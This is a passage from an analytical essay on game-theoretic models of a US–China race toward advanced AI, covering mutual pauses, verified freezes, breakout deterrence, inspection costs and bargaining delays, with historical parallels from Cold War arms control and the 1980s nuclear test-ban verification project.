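The definition of "pause" matters even more. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post with a simpler model, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause. A mutual pause can hold if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is at least 10%. At a 15% risk, the same formula requires catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Governments would need to fear catastrophe considerably more to accept a real halt than to accept careful development.

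Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar threshold in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than coming second, and racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Racing then adds 30 to its expected payoff. If the shared harm from racing is below 30, each country races whatever the other does. If the harm is greater, a joint slowdown can hold, but only if both countries agree about the risk and can check on each other.

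### What happens when rivals can see each other's progress?

Checking on a rival may also reveal its progress, and knowing this can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. This level is the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, when they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

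If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1, and the leader sets its safety at 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and an almost 20% chance of winning without disaster is better than nothing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, because the second team would then have to give up all safety to win. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

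Armstrong and colleagues also compare what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Largest possible difference in capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

They call this the "curse of too much information". It is always safest when neither side knows how strong anyone is, including itself, but no government with a serious AI program could return to that ignorance. The practical comparison is between the last two columns, where openness can help if enmity is low and skill matters little.

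In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and they use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small lead determines the winner. In their main simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, close rivals who can see each other gain little by cutting corners and quickly become more careful, while a weak country that cannot see its rival becomes careful more slowly.

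In Roussel and colleagues' model, decisiveness is the inverse of σ. They set σ to 0.1 and 0.2, which gives decisiveness values of 10 and 5, one on each side of the switching point. The exact switching point depends on other assumptions, but a modest disagreement about luck can reverse the conclusion about whether openness is dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a weapon, and were working in secret and taking more risks. If AI follows the same path, opening laboratories to inspectors early would be safer than waiting until the race is nearly over.

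The Cold War cases fit the model loosely. The United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, so accurate information might have slowed the buildup. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when Sputnik, a public success by a close rival, pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite program. These cases illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few to test it, and they show countries hurrying more clearly than they show them neglecting safety.

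Neither model includes agreements, so information cannot serve the main purpose of verification, which is to let one country restrain itself on the condition that the other does too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed as they watch each other, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

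Faster detection isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When trust is moderate, quicker news of a rival's decision can make each firm wait for the other to stop first. The safest inspection would probably confirm that a country is obeying a limit without revealing how close it is to its rival.

### Governments may not share the same fear

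The main objection to the argument for a pause is that governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ between them. Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same C and leave differing beliefs to later work, but their thresholds show what could happen if beliefs differed.

Suppose the gap is 0.1, the leader puts the cost at 5, and the laggard puts it at 2. The leader pauses whatever happens, because 5 is above its threshold of 4.3. The laggard races, because 2 is below its threshold of 2.8. If both governments put the cost at 5, or both put it at 2, the leader could not end up pausing while the laggard raced at a gap this small.

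If the beliefs are swapped, so that the leader puts the cost of catastrophe at 2 and the laggard puts it at 5, both will join a mutual pause. At this gap, the leader needs a feared cost of only 0.4 to join. A mutual pause therefore depends on the laggard's fear, and persuading Beijing of the danger would do more for a deal than frightening Washington further.

Fear can even speed up a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries close to deploying a powerful system. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each country 1,000. The country that deploys first expects −130 and the other expects −200, so each wants to be first. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, both results would be far worse, but going first would still be better by 70 because both countries bear the cost of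 a catastrophe whichever deploys first.

Tan's result depends on comparing going first with going second, because someone must deploy in his race. A cap is meant to let both countries refrain, in which case each would get zero, which is better than −130. Tan's point about unequal beliefs is harder to answer. If each government thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, going first seems to cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The more a government fears catastrophe, the more it values that reduction and the harder it races.

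Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that concern is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans thought it threatened humanity. In response, the United States issued an executive order, 28 countries agreed to a declaration at Bletchley Park, and governments formed a network of AI safety institutes.

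Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls are mainly American. It also all points the same way, although President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control. He also opposed stretching national security too far, presumably with American export controls in mind. Such statements show that leaders know about the risk, but not how much worse they think a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

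### Fear does not settle when to negotiate

None of these models lets a country choose when to negotiate, and in most of them each side decides only once. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed or choose when to stop, but they can't hold out for better terms. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses at a chosen distance beyond what is safe, and the follower races until it draws level, without any bargaining.

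Under the payoffs of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard could gain by delaying a pause. With a gap of 0.2, a mutual pause gives the laggard a 12% chance of a safe win, compared with 50% at parity. Suppose the laggard rates the harm of catastrophe at 4, enough for it to pause today if it could not pause later. It would still prefer to catch up first and then pause, as long as the delay carried less than about an 8.5% risk of catastrophe. If it rated the harm at 8, it would still accept a risk of up to about 4.5%.

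## Does a verified freeze keep the leader ahead?

In theory, a freeze in place should suit the leader, because the gap between the countries lasts as long as both obey. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how long such a freeze could hold if each country might cheat. Computing power keeps growing during the freeze, so the later a laggard started cheating, the faster it would overtake the leader. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain a freeze for just under 19 months.

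That freeze begins once AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning, which it cannot do yet. From that point, a leader working at full speed would need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

### Why a six-month lead takes a year to close

Catch-up time is how long a laggard that keeps advancing needs to reach a leader that has stopped. In Gan's example, a laggard six months behind needs 12 months, because most of its speed comes from learning what the leader already knows, and it slows down as there is less left to learn.

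The laggard advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a).

The formula divides the progress the laggard first gets from diffusion by the progress it gets from its own research, adds one, takes the natural logarithm, and divides the result by the monthly rate of diffusion.

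Suppose the gap is six units and the laggard starts by closing one unit a month, 0.8 through diffusion and 0.2 through its own research. Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, so the laggard takes twelve months to catch up instead of the six it would take at its starting speed. After six months it still has 1.9 units to go, and by the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

In Gan's full model, computing power also grows and better AI speeds up research. In this model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the laggard's early progress.

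Gan did not measure the 81% diffusion share but calculated it from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures follow *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies distill American models and use American algorithms. In the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The model therefore shows how much China would have to depend on American discoveries for the one-year estimate to be right, but it can't confirm that estimate.

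If China is that dependent, better security would help the leader a good deal. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. The two cuts differ in size, and Gan does not estimate how hard either would be to achieve.

### Freezing alone or together

A leader could pause alone for as long as the laggard needs to catch up, which is 12 months in the example. It could also slow down and stay ahead indefinitely, if it moved at least as fast as the laggard's own research. That is only 13% of the leader's full speed, and because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the leader could manage it with less than 1% of its computing power. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to react if anything went wrong.

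A joint freeze can last longer. Gan estimates the chance of a catastrophe before the first country completes the takeoff, using an illustrative scenario in which a race is extremely dangerous.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

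For the first year, a joint freeze is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone. Most of its value comes from the extra time for safety research in the second year, so it matters whether the freeze can last that long. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint freeze still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

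### What deters a breakout

A breakout is a secret advance by one country while the other keeps to the agreement. Gan uses a game to study when a country would attempt one. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the laggard accepts or refuses. If the laggard refuses, the two race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance.

Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4. They share control equally if they both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives four possible payoffs:

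- **Cooperation**, when both pause, pays 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **Breakout**, when a country advances and its rival fails to respond, pays 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- **Racing**, when both advance, pays 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- **Waiting**, when a country pauses while its rival advances, pays 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| Leader's payoff, laggard's payoff | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
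| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan assumes that without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, enough fear of catastrophe can make a joint pause stable without inspectors.

Monitoring makes a breakout risky because the other country may detect it in time to respond. The response window is how long that country has to detect the breakout and still respond before losing its position. For the leader, the window is the laggard's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The main example sets this restart time at zero. If inspectors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, their chance of doing so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

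If they succeed, the leader restarts and the cheating country gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise it gets 3.2. Obeying pays 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%. With a 12-month window, this requires a rate of 0.0319 a month, at which inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a breakout. In general, the least monitoring that deters a breakout is

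m = ln[(breakout − racing)/(cooperation − racing)]/w = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. The minimum rate needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the required monitoring lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

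At the start of the freeze, the minimum necessary monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still above the 1.0 from racing. But this much monitoring would reassure only a government that trusts its rival to weigh the odds correctly. If the rival cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring that both countries would accept catches a breakout within 12 months only about half the time. A leader that insisted on a 90% chance of catching one in that time would need six times the minimum, far more than either country would accept.

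Deterrence also depends on the leader being willing to carry out its threat to restart. In the example it would be, because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth only 0.6. If the leader thought a race was too dangerous to join, it would not restart even after detecting cheating, so the laggard could cheat openly.

### How a freeze weakens while the gap stays the same

During the freeze, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles only once a year. A laggard that breaks out after a year therefore has as far to go as on the first day, but its research is twice as fast.

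The simple formula shows the effect. Doubling the laggard's own research cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, and doubling it again cuts it to about five. The time falls by less than half each year because the rate of diffusion does not change. The full model gives similar results:

| Months into the freeze | Catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Can the freeze hold? |
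|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but by month 24 each country would give up 1.8 to secure a benefit of 1.5, so both would rather race.

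An agreement that kept its original inspection rules would weaken sooner. If monitoring stayed at the rate that is just sufficient on the first day, the chance of catching a breakout in time would fall from 32% to 17% by month 24. Cheating would then yield 2.8 on average, compared with 2.5 for obeying. A promise to detect any breakout within ten months would be good enough at the start but useless after a year, when the laggard needs only 8.61 months.

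Tests of each side's models would show none of this, since the models would score the same as on the day the two sides signed. In Powell's account of bargaining, a country's growing strength upsets a settlement. Here the laggard's strength grows in a form that the leader could easily overlook.

Cheaper monitoring greatly helps the freeze hold, and so does the leader's ability to restart quickly. The table shows the last month in which the freeze can hold.

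| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Leader needs one month | Leader needs two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

If monitoring costs twice as much, a freeze needs a response window of 13.8 months, but the leader has only 12 on the first day. If it costs half as much, the freeze can hold until month 31.8. It would not collapse even then, because the leader would restart as planned at month 36, before a cheating laggard could overtake it. Halving the cost therefore extends the freeze by at least 13 months. Requiring both countries to do equal safety research would also extend the baseline freeze.

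How fast chips accumulate matters about as much. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline freeze could hold only until month 10.9. Actual growth seems to be slower than Gan assumes, which would make the dates too early. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If an agreement also stopped chip stocks from growing, the catch-up time in this model would stay at 12 months.

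Chips can also make the end of a freeze dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls computing power that nobody is using for AI development "dry tinder", because it could fuel very rapid progress once an agreement ends.

However, the leader can still win the race after a successful breakout. Suppose the laggard cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The laggard overtakes the frozen leader, but then has nobody to learn from and advances at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule, passes the laggard and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. In this example, the breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the laggard can use it to gain a military advantage.

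### Closer rivals have less time to react

The response window is so long in the main example because the laggard is weak on its own. Gan also considers laggards that are just as far behind but rely less on diffusion.

| Diffusion's share of the laggard's early progress | Speed of the laggard's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after two years (months) | Last month the freeze can hold |
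|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | 1.7 | Never |
| None | 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 | 1.2 | Never |

A laggard that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest acceptable window would fall to 3.45 months, so a freeze could begin. The freeze could last only about five months by Gan's formula.

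China may be closer to the middle of that table than to the top. In the main example, the laggard's own research moves only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, which under Gan's rule for diminishing returns would give it about 38% of the leader's research speed. At that speed, a laggard would catch a halted leader in roughly eight months, and a freeze would fail between month 2.5 and month 8. This inference assumes that China could use its chips for research as effectively as the United States. If it could, the AI Futures Project's guess of a year is too long.

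When the two countries have equal capability, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead. But a cheating country probably needs a substantial lead before it can exploit its position. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. If the cheating country needs as much progress as the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff would bring, a freeze can hold until month 12.4. If nine months' worth is enough, the freeze can hold until month 5.7. If six months' worth is enough, it can never begin.

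This is a problem for an equal ceiling, which is designed to let the laggard catch up. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, both countries would raise a common ceiling together and then pause from 2035 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), its authors think China would sign partly because an "enforced tie" is better than losing. In Gan's terms, that tie would also remove the leader's head start in responding to a breakout, and the pause would have to last five years.

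### How firm are the dates?

Plan A's defenders reasonably reply that a cheating country could not use most of its chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to monitored data centers. With the remaining 1.5%, a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan assumes instead that the laggard can secretly run its normal research program. Inspections then change only the chance of catching it, but good inspections would also limit how much it could hide. In the simple formula, restricting the laggard's secret research to 1.5% of its computing power raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 26. That is probably still an underestimate, because in the formula the laggard absorbs the leader's methods as quickly with a few chips as with many. Thorough chip counting could therefore make a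 freeze last much longer than 19 months, but only if the hidden share were that small. Current estimates of China's smuggled chips are far too uncertain to show that it is.

The payoffs are also invented, and modest changes to them change the dates a lot. In the main example, each country would have half the control after a race, but a leader would probably expect more. If its share were 55%, the freeze could hold only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9. A laggard that expects little from either cooperating or racing is more tempted to cheat, much as Fearon found that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce.

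The freeze can fail if a race is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The game assumes a 40% risk from a race, but the takeoff scenario assumes 80%. With the scenario's own risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheating laggard win than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the freeze can hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the freeze is worth much less to both countries. They would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

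The laggard has to worry about cheating too. Gan calculates the leader's response window from a model of research but assumes the laggard's is 12 months throughout. But a leader also accumulates chips during a freeze. If 12 months of full-speed progress would let the leader win decisively, the laggard's window shrinks faster than the leader's, and the freeze can hold only until month 12.4. The laggard could then be the first to leave the freeze.

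In every case where a country has any time to respond, that time shrinks as computing power grows. This result is much firmer than any of the dates. For example, doubling the takeoff to 36 months moves the baseline date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

Even before those dates, the countries might not cooperate, because in this game neither gains by stopping if it expects the other to race. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that inspections use resources but reveal no secrets a rival could exploit, so real inspections would probably be harder to agree on.

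### What stalling does to a later freeze

The countries in this game cannot renegotiate or choose when to open talks. But the results suggest that if a laggard stalls until it has nearly caught up, a verified deal may be harder to sustain.

In the simple formula, with everything else unchanged, the catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months once the gap shrinks to about 38% of its original size. A laggard that closed the gap by building up its computing power would reach that point earlier, because its research would also be faster. More equal countries might also expect more equal shares of control, which would reduce the laggard's temptation to cheat. Gan does not combine the two effects, so it is unclear which would be larger.

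This weakens the case for stalling in the earlier worked example, where waiting a year was worth 44.3 units to the laggard and signing at once was worth 40. That comparison assumed the later deal would hold. If the laggard would get nothing without a deal, a 10% chance that the two countries could no longer enforce one by then would make signing at once the better choice. A laggard that expected to do fairly well in a race would tolerate a higher chance of failure.

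## Does ready verification shorten the stalling?

Better verification makes a deal worth more, but a government deciding when to sign compares a deal today with a deal later. If better verification raises the value of both in the same proportion, it doesn't change which one the government prefers.

In the earlier worked example, a laggard that is catching up would get 40 of the 100 units a cap creates if it signed today, and 50 if it signed in a year. Let q₀ be the chance that a deal signed today would hold, q₁ the chance that a deal signed in a year would hold, and S the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. If a failed deal is worth nothing, the laggard signs today only when

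40 × q₀ > 50 × S × q₁.

When verification would be as good now as next year (q₀ = q₁), its quality doesn't affect the decision to delay. Ready verification changes the timing only if, without it, a deal today would be harder to check than one next year. That is probably true of AI, because inspectors could count chips in declared data centers now but would need at least another year or two to be able to check training runs.

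### How reliable does today's deal have to be?

Suppose a deal signed in a year would be 95% reliable. A deal signed today would be 70% reliable with current verification tools, or 95% if better ones were ready.

| Monthly risk of catastrophe | Reliability of a deal today | Laggard: sign now or wait | Leader: sign now or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 28 or 37.3 | 42 or 37.3 |
| 2% | 95% | 38 or 37.3 | 57 or 37.3 |
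| 1% | 70% | 28 or 42.1 | 42.0 or 42.1 |
| 1% | 95% | 38 or 42.1 | 57 or 42.1 |

At a risk of 2% a month, ready tools are just enough to end the stalling. The laggard needs today's deal to be about 93% reliable before it will sign, so improving reliability from 70% to 90% would take a lot of engineering without ending the stalling. At a risk of 1%, it stalls even with the better tools, because it gains more from its growing share than it loses from another year of danger. It would sign only if it expected next year's deal to be less than about 86% reliable. That could happen if chips accumulate and breakouts become faster, as they do in Gan's model.

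Ready tools still help at the lower risk, because they give the leader something to bargain with. When today's deal is 70% reliable, it is worth 70 units to the two countries combined, while waiting is worth 84.2. No split of 70 can make both countries better off than waiting, so delay is sensible. At 95% reliability, today's deal is worth 95, and the leader can offer the laggard 45 units instead of 40. Allowing for the chance of failure, that offer is worth 42.8 to the laggard, slightly more than the 42.1 it expects from waiting. The leader's share is worth 52.3, well above the 42.1 it also expects from waiting.

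The promise of better verification tools, by contrast, gives a laggard a reason to wait. At a risk of 2%, a laggard that expected verification to stay 70% reliable would sign now, because signing is worth 28 units and waiting is worth 27.5. If it learned that inspectors would have 95% reliable tools in a year, it would wait. A research program on verification could therefore prolong the stalling until the new tools are ready.

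A failed deal might be worth something, since the countries would go back to racing. If a failed deal were worth 20 units to the laggard, it would make the same choice in all four rows of the table. The calculation also takes the terms at each date as given, but governments have to bargain over them.

### A deal that will hold is worth fighting over

In Fearon's 1998 model, two countries that have held out over two rival deals and settled on one must then decide each day whether to keep it. A country that receives a share s of the yearly benefits will keep the deal if

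r × D ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − s)].

Here r is the rate at which it discounts the future, D is the time its rival needs to detect cheating and respond, a is the yearly gain from cheating until then, and c is the yearly loss from having no deal. Better verification shortens D. In the slowest case, the average time the countries spend bargaining is

T = d/[r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)],

where d is the yearly difference between the two deals. D does not appear in this formula.

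Suppose two countries are negotiating over two possible deals, each of which would give one country a benefit of 1 a year and the other nothing. Without a deal, each country loses 5 a year. Both discount the future by 10% a year, and a country gains 100 a year from undetected cheating. Either deal will hold only if the response to cheating comes within about six months. If inspections allow a response only after a year, neither deal would hold, so the countries have no reason to bargain seriously. If they allow one within three months, either deal would hold, but each country waits for the other to give in, which delays agreement by an average of one year. Cutting the three months to three days doesn't shorten this delay.

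Ready verification might even lengthen the stalling, because countries hold out longer over a deal they expect to last. If strong verification led both governments to discount a cap's benefits by 5% a year instead of 10%, the average delay would double to two years.

Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks. In the last three rounds under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, governments argued mainly over who should make concessions and much less over cheating. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Governments had a reason to fight over the details of a GATT deal because they expected it to bind them.

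The result is weaker if countries can compromise. In models where both sides know everything and can propose any terms, they usually agree at once. When each side has secrets, as rival AI programs do, some models still produce long delays and others don't. Fearon says we cannot tell from bargaining theory which to expect.

Records of past negotiations probably understate how much verification matters. Governments seldom bargain seriously over deals they could not enforce, so historians mostly study talks where cheating already looked manageable. Ready verification may therefore help mainly by getting serious talks started, after which stalling over terms becomes visible.

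### What else would inspectors see?

Inspectors who can detect a violation may also see things that help their own government win a race or a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one country might arm and the other might inspect it, and a deal has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency.** Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected country would rather comply.
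- **Security.** Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

If deterring a breakout takes at least a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection that achieves more than 50% gives away a decisive advantage, no level of inspection will work. This can happen even when both governments want the deal and neither is bluffing.

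Without this conflict, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could look everywhere. Gan limits monitoring by the resources it uses, while Coe and Vaynman treat those resources as negligible and limit monitoring by the secrets it reveals.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting its sites and interviewing its staff would have shown his enemies how to reach him. The CIA had already placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the office and to Saddam's palaces even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

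Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that check compliance while protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, both governments knew that some violations could escape these inspections and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

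The features that make the conflict severe in Coe and Vaynman's account are common in AI, which they do not discuss. The activity to be limited is easy to disguise as civilian work, and it sits next to other secrets. Governments want to restrain the military use of such technologies without giving up the civilian use, a general difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. A data center that trains a forbidden model may also serve millions of ordinary customers, and an inspector might see their data as well.

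The leader has more to lose from inspections of training. Re-running parts of the training would expose the code, data and model snapshots that a laggard would most like to copy. In Gan's simple formula, leaks that doubled the rate of diffusion would cut the laggard's catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. The leader would then have less time to respond to a breakout, so inspections meant to protect the deal could weaken it.

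The laggard probably has more to lose from a chip count. Most American chips are easy to find already, while an honest Chinese count would reveal smuggled chips and perhaps the routes they took. It could also reveal weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not to know. A laggard that has hinted at hidden capacity would be in a similar position, since it would have had good reason to publish an impressive count already.

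Each side can therefore object honestly to the inspections that the other finds easiest to accept. Verifying a cap on chips, which already suits the American side, would expose China more, while verifying a cap on training methods or model abilities would expose the United States more. Negotiators can't treat a tool as ready if it detects violations well but also reveals a lot else. The AI equivalent of the missile sensor would be a trusted cluster that reported only whether a training run broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could do the same job, but each government would have to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated the inspection team. Iraq had good reason to doubt this about its inspectors.

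### Did monitoring stations remove an excuse for nuclear testing?

People sometimes object to verification when their real objection is to something else. Fearon notes that American military officers who doubted whether the SALT I arms treaty could be monitored often simply disliked its terms. If verification is only an excuse, a government should have to sign or find another objection once the tools are ready. The 1980s talks on banning nuclear tests let us check this fairly directly.

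In July 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a five-month halt to Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. President Reagan refused. According to *Reagan not ready yet*, an August 1985 news report, he said the Soviet Union was ahead in developing and modernizing nuclear weapons, and that the United States would be willing to accept a permanent halt once it had caught up.

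A White House (1985) statement that December gave further reasons. It said the United States had to test to keep its weapons reliable and its deterrent credible, and that a complete ban was a long-term aim that depended on deep arms cuts, a better balance of conventional forces and better verification. The White House wanted to improve verification of two unratified 1970s treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but called this "quite separate" from a halt to testing.

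The Soviet government had said that verification would not prevent a nuclear test ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, tested this claim by agreeing with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on May 28, 1986, to set up seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. Cochran, who conceived the project, recounted in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the first station in Kazakhstan opened on July 9 and that there were three by the end of August, each about 200 kilometers from the test site near Semipalatinsk.

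Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground. American methods used from outside the Soviet Union officially had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty at that time, so 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Stations inside the country could also record other types of wave. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain that combining Z independent methods, each with uncertainty factor K, reduces the factor to K^(1/√Z). Three methods would cut the factor from 2 to about 1.5 and narrow the range to 100–225 kilotons.

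Three stations were far from a system for policing a total ban. Cochran cites a calculation by other seismologists that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if a cheating country muffled its explosions in large caverns. American officials could reasonably have said in 1986 that nobody had yet shown that such a network would work. The three stations did show that the Soviet government would admit American scientists and their instruments, which it had long resisted.

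The stations had an immediate effect on Congress. On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year. NRDC says its project led to the vote, though it has an interest in taking credit. The House gave up the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arguments Against a Test Ban Fizzle* argued that the administration could no longer complain about a lack of access to data. It also quoted Ray Kidder, a physicist at an American weapons laboratory, who thought that inspection, maintenance and non-nuclear tests should keep old warheads working.

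Reagan's argument barely changed, but he reordered it. In a speech that September (White House, 1986), he gave four reasons to keep testing: to make sure weapons worked, to harden other equipment against attack, to keep ahead of Soviet defenses and to avoid being surprised by a Soviet breakthrough. He said the United States was "still playing catchup". He added only after these reasons that a ban might not be verifiable. In October, the White House (1986) again put verification of the older treaties first, and said testing could end only when the country no longer depended on nuclear deterrence.

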